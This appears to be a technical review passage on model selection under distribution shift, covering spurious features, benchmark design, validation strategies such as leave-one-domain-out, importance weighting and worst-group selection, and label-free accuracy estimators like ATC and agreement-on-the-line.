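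1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

Suppose all the nuisance weights have size 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and C is 1. With 40 nuisance features, the formula doesn't guarantee that any positive predictions change. With 50, at least 22% of them change, and with 100, at least 99%. Each feature has a small effect, but under the shift the effects all act in the same direction and add up. In ordinary validation data, the nuisance features vary in both directions, so their effects largely cancel out and the weakness barely affects the validation score.

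Wrong labels make a classifier give weight to nuisance features. The signal features point to the correct label, so the classifier can fit a wrong one only by using other features that set that example apart. Sanyal and colleagues tested this in simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped. As the training set grew, validation accuracy rose and shifted accuracy fell. More examples gave a better estimate of the signal, but they also added wrong labels to fit (60 among 300 examples, 600 among 3,000), so the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. With correct labels, more data improved both accuracies.

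The simulated shift was unusually harsh because the researchers tailored it to each classifier, pushing every nuisance feature against that classifier's weight. As they turned the shift toward a direction unrelated to the weights, the correlation gradually became positive again.

Their satellite image experiment used the same shift for every model. They chose five classes of object and selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of class and world region, which made region a spurious feature. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The shifted images came from later years. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and penalty on large weights.

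Among networks that fitted the noisy labels exactly, those with higher validation accuracy did worse on the later images. The correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on the later images was positive among networks that fitted correct labels exactly. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks that had not fully fitted the noisy labels because their training was stopped early, their penalties were stronger or they were narrower. These networks had memorised fewer of the wrong labels, which requires less reliance on irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues think the correlation was weaker than with correct labels because any training on wrong labels does some harm, and fitting them exactly does the most.

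The negative correlation disappeared when the researchers removed the link between region and class, so noise alone did not reverse the ranking in this experiment. They suggest that a network that relies on an easy spurious feature makes little use of the harder, more reliable features, which then act as extra nuisance features.

Noise in half the labels is far more than one would expect in a carefully made dataset, so the experiment shows that this reversal can happen, not that it is common. A network that reaches 100% training accuracy on labels known to contain errors has memorised those errors. Developers can treat this as a warning sign that an earlier checkpoint may be a better choice, even if its validation accuracy is lower.

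Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also found that label noise makes ordinary training more vulnerable to spurious features. Methods that resist noise helped in their synthetic experiments but did not reliably beat ordinary training on real benchmarks.

### Can a benchmark with a rising line detect spurious features?

On many benchmarks, models with higher validation accuracy also do better on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks don't test for spurious features, so the trend doesn't show that such features do little harm in practice.

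In Colored MNIST, for example, if colour still matched the label 80% of the time under the shift, shifted accuracy would be 75 + 5w. The models would lie exactly on a rising line, and the most accurate one would rely entirely on colour. A developer could not tell from the line that this model would fail if colour later became unreliable.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that was supposed to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It learned to detect chest tubes instead, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The network will also do well at a second hospital if patients there already have tubes in when they are X-rayed. But it will fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

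Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same authors, states the main condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse or become weak enough under the shift. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues checked still show a rising line. They call these benchmarks "misspecified". Ordinary training works well on them, so this use of the word is nearly the opposite of Teney and colleagues'. To build better benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

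Their argument is convincing for comparing methods for avoiding spurious features, but it matters less to a developer who will use the model under the same shift that the benchmark measures. If the line rises on that benchmark, the model with the highest validation accuracy is a good choice for that shift, whatever features it uses. A collection of benchmarks chosen for lacking a rising line, as they advise, can't show how often reversals occur. A missing line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for spurious features. The models could be scattered because the test set is small, or because the training seeds gave different results.

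### Subsets hidden by the average

A rising line for a whole test set can hide a falling one for part of it. To look for such parts, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

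correlation(validation accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size S. The researchers then measured the correlation on models that the search had not used. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
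|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in a different photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera-trap photos, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

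For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the subset. The trend can fall on 77% of the examples and still rise overall if the gain on the rest is large enough. For example, if a better model loses 1 point on the 77% and gains 10 on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

A search for negative correlations should find some by luck, but those would not hold for new models. The result held for new models, including when they came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method doesn't just pick out hard examples.

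It is less clear that spurious features are the cause. If an example is mislabelled, a model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong, and better models will do this more often. Label errors could therefore explain part of a small subset, but hardly 77% of the X-rays. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in some lung conditions and in the presence of support devices, which include tubes. This is consistent with the chest-tube explanation but doesn't prove it. Most of the other datasets lack such information, and when the researchers had AI models describe the subsets, the results were inconsistent.

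The correlations also don't show how much accuracy the network with the highest validation accuracy loses on these subsets. A correlation of −0.3 means that validation accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the objection, which they trace to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't really spurious if it holds in aggregate. They reply that a link between occupation and gender, for instance, may hold in both the training and test data and still lead to errors for people who don't fit it. Both sides have a point, because they judge models by different standards. Someone who cares about average accuracy can accept that accuracy on the shifted data rises with validation accuracy, but anyone who has to serve every group also needs scores for each group.

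The same study helps to explain the conflicting results on tumour images. Across its 944 tumour models, which vary in architecture and start from either pretrained or untrained weights, validation accuracy correlates positively with accuracy on the full set of images from each new hospital. Teney and colleagues compared checkpoints of a single network, most with validation accuracy above 95%, and found that shifted accuracy fell as validation accuracy rose. Both results can hold if shifted accuracy rises over most of the range of validation accuracy and falls near the top, as it did for the classifiers that were trained to differ.

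The examples in these subsets depend on the models' training data. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks, and found positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the validation and shifted images may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

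### Training on sources that differ

If a model relies on colour because colour predicts the label throughout the training data, one remedy is to add data from sources where it predicts the label less well. Some methods then look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across all the sources. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that this can fail even when the data contain enough information. In the cases they construct, an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can do so if a related problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and it rests on their own assumption, which is motivated by a well-known conjecture but not derived from it.

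Their second result is more useful in practice. In a simplified linear setting, the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to

1 / (number of sources × γ²)

where γ now measures how much the spurious features differ between sources. Doubling that difference helps as much as having four times as many sources. If the sources don't differ in this respect at all, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable feature.

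*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports experiments on Colored MNIST that support the same conclusion. Adding a source in which colour matched the label 70% of the time still left a large gap between the worst source and the typical one, but the gap was much smaller after adding a source in which colour usually didn't match the label.

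A model that follows colour on a share w of the inputs scores 75 + 15w on the standard training source where colour is right 90% of the time and 75 + 5w on the one where it is right 80% of the time. The difference, 10w, shows how much the model relies on colour. The average of the two scores also rises with w, so a developer who looks only at the average will think a model that relies more on colour is better.

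## Which data should decide the choice?

Ordinary validation averages scores over all the training sources, but there are other ways to use labelled data to choose a network. Each way, including averaging, depends on its own assumption about how the shifted data relate to the data at hand.

Researchers call each source of data a domain, for example one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. Suppose a developer has training data from domains A, B and C and will use the model on domain D.

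| Selector | How it picks | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Highest accuracy on pooled held-out examples from A, B and C | D is similar enough to A, B and C to keep the models in order |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train a copy of each setting on two domains and test it on the third, for all three; take the best average and retrain on all the data | D comes from the same process that produced A, B and C |
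| Shifted validation set | Highest accuracy on a further labelled domain, E, kept out of training | The shift to E resembles the shift to D |
| Importance weighting | Lowest validation loss after giving more weight to inputs that are common in D | An input has the same label probabilities everywhere, and D's inputs also occur in training |
| Worst-group accuracy | Highest accuracy on whichever known group the model handles worst | D mixes the same groups in unknown proportions |
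| Oracle | Highest accuracy on labelled examples from D | The developer has labels that are normally missing |

### Three selectors on seven datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the first two selectors and the oracle in DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets with three to six domains each. Each domain serves in turn as the unseen one. For each training method and unseen domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and used each selector to choose among them. The first version of the study covers nine training methods and 45,900 networks. For the published version, they reran every experiment with 14 methods and 58,000 networks.

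The table gives percent accuracy on the unseen domains, with the first version's result before the slash and the published version's after it. Plain training minimises the average loss, with no special measures against a shift.

| | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, all seven datasets | 67.0 / 66.6 | 63.8 / 63.2 | 68.9 / 68.7 |
| Plain training, without Colored MNIST | 69.5 / 69.1 | 68.7 / 67.6 | 70.7 / 70.5 |
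| Plain training, Colored MNIST only | 52.0 / 51.5 | 34.2 / 36.7 | 58.5 / 57.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST only | 51.8 / 52.0 | 36.3 / 40.3 | 70.2 / 67.7 |

Leave-one-out selection looks more than 3 points worse than ordinary validation, but most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points in the first version and 1.5 in the published one. About half of the remaining gap in the published version comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photos from four camera locations. The gap on TerraIncognita was 4.7 points in the published version but only 1.0 in the first, so this part of the result isn't very stable.

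The oracle's advantage over ordinary validation is just as concentrated. In the published version, it averages about 2 points, and nine tenths of that comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita. On the other five datasets, the oracle's choice was only 0.3 points better on average, so improving the selection method could gain little there.

### Why leave-one-out fails on Colored MNIST

In its three domains, colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 90% domain is the unseen one, colour matches the label only 45% of the time in the other two together, so plain training learns shape. Plain training scored 71.7% on the unseen domain in the published version.

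Leave-one-out selection never tests that situation. It trains one copy on the 80% domain alone, where colour is the best feature, and tests it on the 10% domain, where following colour scores 10%. The other copy trains on the 10% domain, learns that each colour means the opposite label, and scores 20% on the 80% domain. A network that has learned nothing gets 50% on both by guessing, so selection favours a setting that prevents learning. The same happens when the 80% domain is unseen. When the 10% domain is unseen, colour predicts the label in the same direction in the two remaining domains, so selection picks a network that relies on colour, which then scores 10% on the unseen domain. Two guessing networks and one that follows colour would average (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%, which is the published figure for plain training.

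So the copies faced a different problem from the final network. A network learns to use shape when it trains on two domains where colour relates differently to the label, but it learns to use colour when it trains on only one of them. With ten training domains, leaving one out would change the problem much less. Colored MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how well the selector works with many domains, though it does show the risk of using the selector with two.

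Zaveri tried a related selector on tasks with three training domains. The selector scored each setting by the equally weighted sum of its average and lowest accuracy over the left-out domains. Compared with ordinary validation, across ten repeated searches of 100 settings each, it changed accuracy on the unseen domain by −0.12 points for pictures in different styles (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points for product reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). It also required three training runs for each setting instead of one.

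### A good model that the selector discards

Invariant risk minimisation trains a network to use features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, so on Colored MNIST it should favour shape over colour. Under ordinary validation it did no better than plain training, but under oracle selection it scored 70.2% in the first version, against 58.5% for plain training. The random search varied the strength of the method's penalty from 0.1 to 100,000. Some of those settings evidently produced networks that relied mostly on shape, but ordinary validation did not select them because networks that used colour scored higher on the training domains.

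Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters. Comparing methods whose hyperparameters were chosen in different ways can make one look better than it is. In the published results, invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.9% over all seven datasets with oracle selection, while plain training averaged 66.6% with ordinary validation. When both used the same selection method, invariant risk minimisation trailed plain training by 1.2 points with ordinary validation and by 1.8 with oracle selection.

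### A separate shifted validation set

For most WILDS datasets, developers can choose models on a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Koh and colleagues compared this with using an ordinary validation set on six datasets, choosing the hyperparameters and stopping epoch with each set. The table gives scores on the shifted test data, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

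| Dataset and score | Ordinary validation | Shifted validation |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Camera-trap photos, average over species | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Land use from satellite images, worst region | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile user | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
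| Code completion, accuracy | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Shifted validation did better on three datasets and equally well on the other three. The gains are uncertain because each is only 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors, assuming the runs are independent.

Accuracy on familiar data did fall with this selector. For the tumour images, accuracy at the training hospitals dropped from 98.7% to 93.2%. The standard deviation between runs at those hospitals rose from 0.1 to 5.2 points, so the wide spread mentioned earlier came with this selector and wasn't simply a sign of unstable training. At the test hospital, the runs differed widely with either selector.

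A single validation domain can also be misleading, as the tumour data show. Koh and colleagues tried plain training and three other methods: invariant risk minimisation, CORAL (which makes the features' means and covariances similar across hospitals) and group DRO (which concentrates on the hospital with the highest loss).

| Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |
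| Invariant risk minimisation | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| Plain training | 84.9 | 70.3 |

The methods rank in opposite orders at the validation and test hospitals. Choosing a method by its validation score would have lowered the test score by 6 to 11 points. The validation scores lie within 1.3 points of each other, a gap that could easily be chance over ten runs, so the reversal may not be real. Even then, the validation hospital gave no useful guidance. Koh and colleagues had picked the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, which made it an especially hard case for a selection method that assumes the validation and test shifts are similar.

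### When ordinary validation does better

The study of new combinations of familiar attributes, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, points the other way. It compares ways of choosing a checkpoint from each training run, on data such as pictures of shapes in various colours and sizes. Ordinary validation used a tenth of the training data. Shifted validation used examples of a single combination that the researchers had kept out of training. The checkpoint chosen by ordinary validation fell short of the run's best test accuracy by an average of 9.26 points, as mentioned earlier, and the one chosen by shifted validation by 9.97 points. The study also includes a mixed score,

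ordinary accuracy + (shifted accuracy − 100)/10

which came second. The small weight on shifted accuracy was there to avoid checkpoints that did well on the new combination but had not yet learned the familiar ones properly.

The two selectors differ by 0.71 points, which is small compared with the 9 points that both lost. Part of that loss is luck, as with any measured regret.

What could reconcile this with WILDS? One likely factor is the number of domains in the validation set. Suppose each model's accuracy in a domain is the sum of a general quality, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an independent deviation specific to that domain, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If we average over m validation domains and k test domains, the correlation between the two scores is

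1 / √((1 + 9/m)(1 + 9/k))

With one validation domain and one test domain, as in the tumour data, the formula gives a correlation of 0.10. For the camera-trap data, which have 32 validation cameras and 48 test cameras, it gives 0.81. The standard deviations are invented, but the effect of m is general. A model's score on a single held-out combination or hospital mostly reflects how well the model suits it.

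The similarity between the validation shift and the test shift also matters. When cameras are split at random, the validation and test cameras differ from the training cameras in the same kind of way, but one held-out combination of shape and colour may have little in common with the combinations in the test. A shifted validation set can also help more where ordinary validation can't separate the candidates. The tumour networks' 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals left almost no basis for choosing between them, so even a weak signal from a fourth hospital might have improved the choice. In the compositional study, by contrast, ordinary validation could at least separate a half-trained checkpoint from a finished one.

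A developer with many labelled domains can probably set several aside for choosing a network. If only one can be spared, it seems safer to remove weak candidates with ordinary validation first, and to use the extra domain to choose among the rest only when it shows a large difference between them.

### Reweighting the validation data

Sometimes the developer has labelled examples from the training distribution and only unlabelled inputs from the shifted one. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of input x in the two distributions. Importance-weighted validation scores a model h on n validation examples by

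(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

A validation example whose input is three times as common under the shift gets three times the weight. Validation inputs turn up in proportion to p(x), so weighting each by q(x)/p(x) makes them count, on average, in proportion to q(x), as they would under the shift. If the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same (covariate shift), the weighted validation loss estimates the shifted loss. Lawal and colleagues trace the method to Sugiyama and colleagues (2007), who used it for cross-validation, and note that its bias vanishes as the data grow. Ordinary cross-validation stays biased under such a shift however much data there is.

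Suppose 90% of the validation photos show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, but the model will be used on photos that are 30% day and 70% night. Each daytime photo then gets a weight of 1/3, and each night photo gets a weight of 7.

| Model | Day | Night | Ordinary validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 70% | 93.4% | 77.8% |
| Second | 93% | 80% | 91.7% | 83.9% |

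Weighting reverses the choice and selects the right network. It also makes the estimate noisier, because most of the score now depends on a few night photos. A common approximation of the effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. Here that average is 5, so the effective number for 1,000 photos is about 200. If only 1% of the photos showed night scenes, it would be about 20.

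When the assumption fails, weighting can make the choice of model worse. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour indicate different labels more often under the shift than in training, so weighting gives more influence to the images where they differ. But for those images in the training data, colour usually indicates the correct label. A model that relies on colour therefore scores 74% on weighted validation, while one that relies on shape scores 53%. This gap is wider than under ordinary validation, although the shape model is far better under the shift. No weighting of the old labels can show that the relation between colour and label has changed.

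Weighting the validation examples also cannot help when none of them resemble the shifted data. In one protein task from Nagarsekar and colleagues, the networks train on protein variants with below-median fitness, and every test variant is fitter than any in training. The network with the lowest validation loss had a mean squared error of 22.9 on the test, while the network that did best on the test had 20.6. The latter was four times as wide, trained with about twice the learning rate and used weaker regularisation. The advantage of such a network appears only beyond the training range, where the developer has no labelled examples to weight.

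### Choosing by the worst group

If the shift changes only how common each known group is, a model's accuracy on the shifted data is Σ q_g · a_g, where q_g is the new share of group g and a_g is the model's accuracy on that group. This average can't fall below the smallest a_g, the model's worst-group accuracy. Choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy therefore gives the best guarantee over all possible mixtures of the groups, without requiring the new shares.

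Selecting by average accuracy can favor a model with much lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose 95% of the validation examples belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority. The first model classifies 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority correctly, and the second classifies 95% and 85% correctly. The first model's average is higher, at 96.1% against 94.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower. The minority is so small that the 25-point difference there affects the average less than the 3-point difference on the majority.

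*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that choosing models by average validation accuracy leads to much poorer performance than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose models for the toxic comments in WILDS. Group DRO, which gave more weight to the rare groups in training, then reached 70.0% on the worst group, against 56.0% for plain training. The validation data came from the same distribution as the training data, so choosing this way required no shifted examples, only a record of which group each comment belonged to.

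Group labels are useful information, and Yu and colleagues argue that worst-group selection should count as oracle selection for any training method that claims to work without them. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy if the groups are small, so a narrow lead means little. The guarantee covers only the recorded groups, so a model may still fail on patients who differ in some way that nobody wrote down.

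### What oracle selection gives away

Oracle selection shows whether the pool contains a good model at all. But choosing a model is a form of learning, and oracle selection does it with data from the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that with unlimited access to the test domain, one could simply train on it. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, reports oracle results alongside ordinary ones but describes the oracle results as optimistic and potentially biased.

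Choosing a network using data from the test domain can leak information in two ways. The chosen network may have scored well by luck on the particular examples used to choose it. Testing it on fresh examples from the same domain corrects for this, so DomainBed chooses on a fifth of the test domain and reports accuracy on the rest. The chosen network may also suit that domain better than others, which fresh examples from the same domain can't correct for.

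Limiting the number of queries reduces both leaks. DomainBed's oracle selection uses only the last checkpoint for each of the 20 hyperparameter settings, and a choice among 20 networks can reveal at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the test labels. If it could use any of 100 checkpoints per setting, the maximum would rise to about 11 bits. But the best checkpoint may have come earlier in the run, so restricted oracle results can be too low as well as too high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried shrinking the oracle's set of labelled examples, but the results varied too much. They also mention adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it, a technique borrowed from differential privacy.

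A second remedy is to make one choice for several test domains. Yu and colleagues measured, in percentage points, how much more accurate the oracle's choice was on the test data than the one made by ordinary validation. They used DomainNet, which contains pictures in six styles, and NICO++, which contains photos of objects in different surroundings.

| Test domains | One per choice | Two per choice | Three per choice |
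|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When each choice covers three domains, the advantage shrinks by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one domain often don't suit the others. Yu and colleagues call this advantage leakage, but it is also the selection regret of ordinary validation. By that measure, ordinary validation did well on both datasets.

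Formal rules don't keep out all information about the test domain. A researcher who has already seen test results can narrow the range of hyperparameters before the official search begins. Pretraining can also bring in test information. On Office-Home, a set of household objects in four styles, Yu and colleagues got 67.9% by retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos, and 65.5% by fine-tuning all of it. Much of the accuracy therefore came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. This hardly matters to a developer who just wants an accurate model, but it distorts comparisons between training methods. When ten methods were ranked with this kind of pretraining and again with no pretraining, the rank correlation was only 0.26. With pretraining on unlabelled images instead, the correlation with the no-pretraining ranking was about 0.6.

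The most reliable protection is a final test, run once after the choice, on domains that nobody has used for any decision. Rules for making the choice should be tested the same way. After studying the shifted scores of all 64 settings on eight tasks, Zaveri designed a rule that keeps the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores. The rule then subtracts the standard deviation between left-out domains from each setting's average score over them, and picks the setting with the highest result. Zaveri then tested the rule, without changing it, on 14 unseen domains from two new datasets.

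With the two datasets weighted equally, the rule beat ordinary validation by 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). It did better in five domains and worse in nine, ranging from 2.7 points better at one wildlife camera to 4.3 points worse on one model of car. By design, the setting it chose scored better on the left-out training domains than the one ordinary validation chose in all 14 cases, but that advantage did not reliably carry over to the new domains.

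## Can a model be chosen without labels from the shifted distribution?

A hospital may have thousands of scans from a new scanner but nobody free to label them. The developer can still compare how the candidate models behave on those scans, such as how confident they are and how often they agree. Without scans from the new scanner, the developer can only examine the trained networks, such as by measuring how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Both kinds of measurement can help predict how well a model will do, but they are less reliable for picking the best one, and they often fail under the same shifts as ordinary validation.

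### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the training data are sick. Model A predicts disease whenever the symptom is present, and model B predicts disease for everyone. At a new clinic, 84% of patients have the symptom, and nobody knows who is sick.

The same unlabelled data could come from either of two kinds of shift, and a different model is better under each. If only the share of sick patients has changed (label shift), 90% of patients must be sick. Model B is then right 90% of the time and model A 88%. If only the share of patients with the symptom has changed, and the symptom is as good a sign of disease as before (covariate shift), 65% of patients are sick. Model A is then right 77% of the time and model B 65%.

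Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on unlabeled shifted data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given the input. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of shift.

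### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Average confidence is a simple estimate of accuracy, but networks tend to be overconfident, especially under a shift. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which only counts how many inputs fall below a threshold:

1. Give every validation example a score s(x), such as the model's confidence.
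2. Find the threshold t for which the share of validation examples with s(x) < t equals the validation error.
3. Estimate the shifted error as the share of shifted inputs with s(x) < t.

Suppose model A gets 90% of 1,000 validation images right. Its threshold is 0.62 if 100 of the images, as many as it gets wrong, have a confidence below that. If 230 of 1,000 shifted images fall below the threshold, the estimated shifted accuracy is 77%. Model B gets 92% right in validation and has a threshold of 0.70, and 300 shifted images fall below that. Its estimate is 70%, so ATC selects model A. An estimate is correct when the number of shifted images below the threshold equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they aren't the same images.

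The most accurate version in Garg and colleagues' tests adjusted the model's class probabilities to match validation accuracy, then scored each image by how concentrated they were on one class. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, 2.7 on satellite images and 3.9 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Errors were larger when the test classes contained kinds of object absent from training, rising from 4.2 to 11.4 points in a dataset of living things and from 10.3 to 18.3 in one of non-living things. On these unfamiliar kinds, estimates based on average confidence were off by 26 and 30 points.

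Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case where ATC provably works. A classifier uses one reliable feature and one spurious feature, and the shift changes only how often the spurious feature matches the label. All the errors, and all the scores below the threshold, come from examples where the two features conflict. If these examples become three times as common, the error rate and the share of scores below the threshold both triple. But if the shift also removes the strongest values of the reliable feature, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

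ATC also fails if the model relies entirely on the spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, both colours are about as common under the shift as in training, so a model that uses only colour is as confident as before. Its estimated accuracy stays at about 85%, while its true accuracy falls to 10%. The model that uses only shape gets an estimate of about 75%, so ATC wrongly picks the colour model, as ordinary validation does.

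*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that changing clutter can also make confidence an unreliable guide to error in radar. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that networks trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so using one correction for all classes can make these differences worse. They fit a separate correction for each class and combine several confidence scores, which reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. However, the corrections still come from validation data and may not hold under the shift.

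### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured agreement between networks, which is the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class. This requires no labels. For each pair of networks, they plotted agreement on shifted data against agreement on validation data, using the probit scale described earlier. When the networks' accuracies fell on a line, the agreements fell on nearly the same line. On later satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. The agreements were scattered when the accuracies were scattered.

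A developer can therefore fit the line without shifted labels:

probit(shifted agreement) = a × probit(validation agreement) + b

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, puts each model's validation accuracy into this formula to estimate its shifted accuracy. If the slope is positive, the estimates rank the models in the same order as validation accuracy, so ALine-S can't improve the choice. But the fit shows whether choosing by validation accuracy is likely to work.

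The second method, ALine-D, can change the order because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Let vᵢ be the probit of model i's validation accuracy and pᵢ the probit of its unknown shifted accuracy. Each pair of models gives one equation:

(pᵢ + pⱼ)/2 = probit(shifted agreement) + a × [(vᵢ + vⱼ)/2 − probit(validation agreement)]

Three models give three equations, enough to find the three unknowns. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the best fit.

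Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.6, and three models have validation accuracies of 95%, 94% and 93%. Every pair agrees on 93% of the validation data. Under the shift, the second and third models agree on 80% of inputs, but the first agrees with each of them on only 74%. For the first and second models, the right side of the equation is 0.643 + 0.9 × (1.600 − 1.476) = 0.755. It is 0.719 for the first and third, and 0.877 for the second and third. So p₁ = 0.755 + 0.719 − 0.877 = 0.597, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%.

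| Model | Validation | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 81% | 72% |
| Second | 94% | 79% | 82% |
| Third | 93% | 77% | 80% |

ALine-D lowers its estimate for the first model because that model disagrees with the other two. This makes sense if most of the models handle the shift well. But if most rely on colour and one relies on shape, the one that disagrees is the best, and ALine-D may rank it last.

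Baek and colleagues compared both methods with ATC. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracies, in percentage points.

| Shifted data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Later satellite images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.97 |
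| Tumour images from a new hospital | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Camera-trap photos from new cameras | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

All three methods did poorly on the last two datasets, where the agreements didn't fall on a clear line (R² was 0.23 and 0.42). Agreement has the advantage that the developer can see this poor fit before choosing a model. Checkpoints from a single training run also gave a usable line, so the check doesn't need many separately trained models. However, the slopes for accuracy and agreement matched only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. Baek and colleagues also left out shifts where accuracy on the shifted data falls as validation accuracy rises, so a straight agreement line doesn't rule out such a shift.

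### From estimating accuracy to choosing a model

An average error of one or two points is often larger than the gap between the leading candidates, so even good estimates can put them in the wrong order. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested how well ten label-free methods rank models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true rankings for ATC and the agreement method.

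| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Pictures in six styles (DomainNet) | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Camera-trap photos | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumour images | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds on land backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Blond men in celebrity photos | 0.39 | 0.16 |
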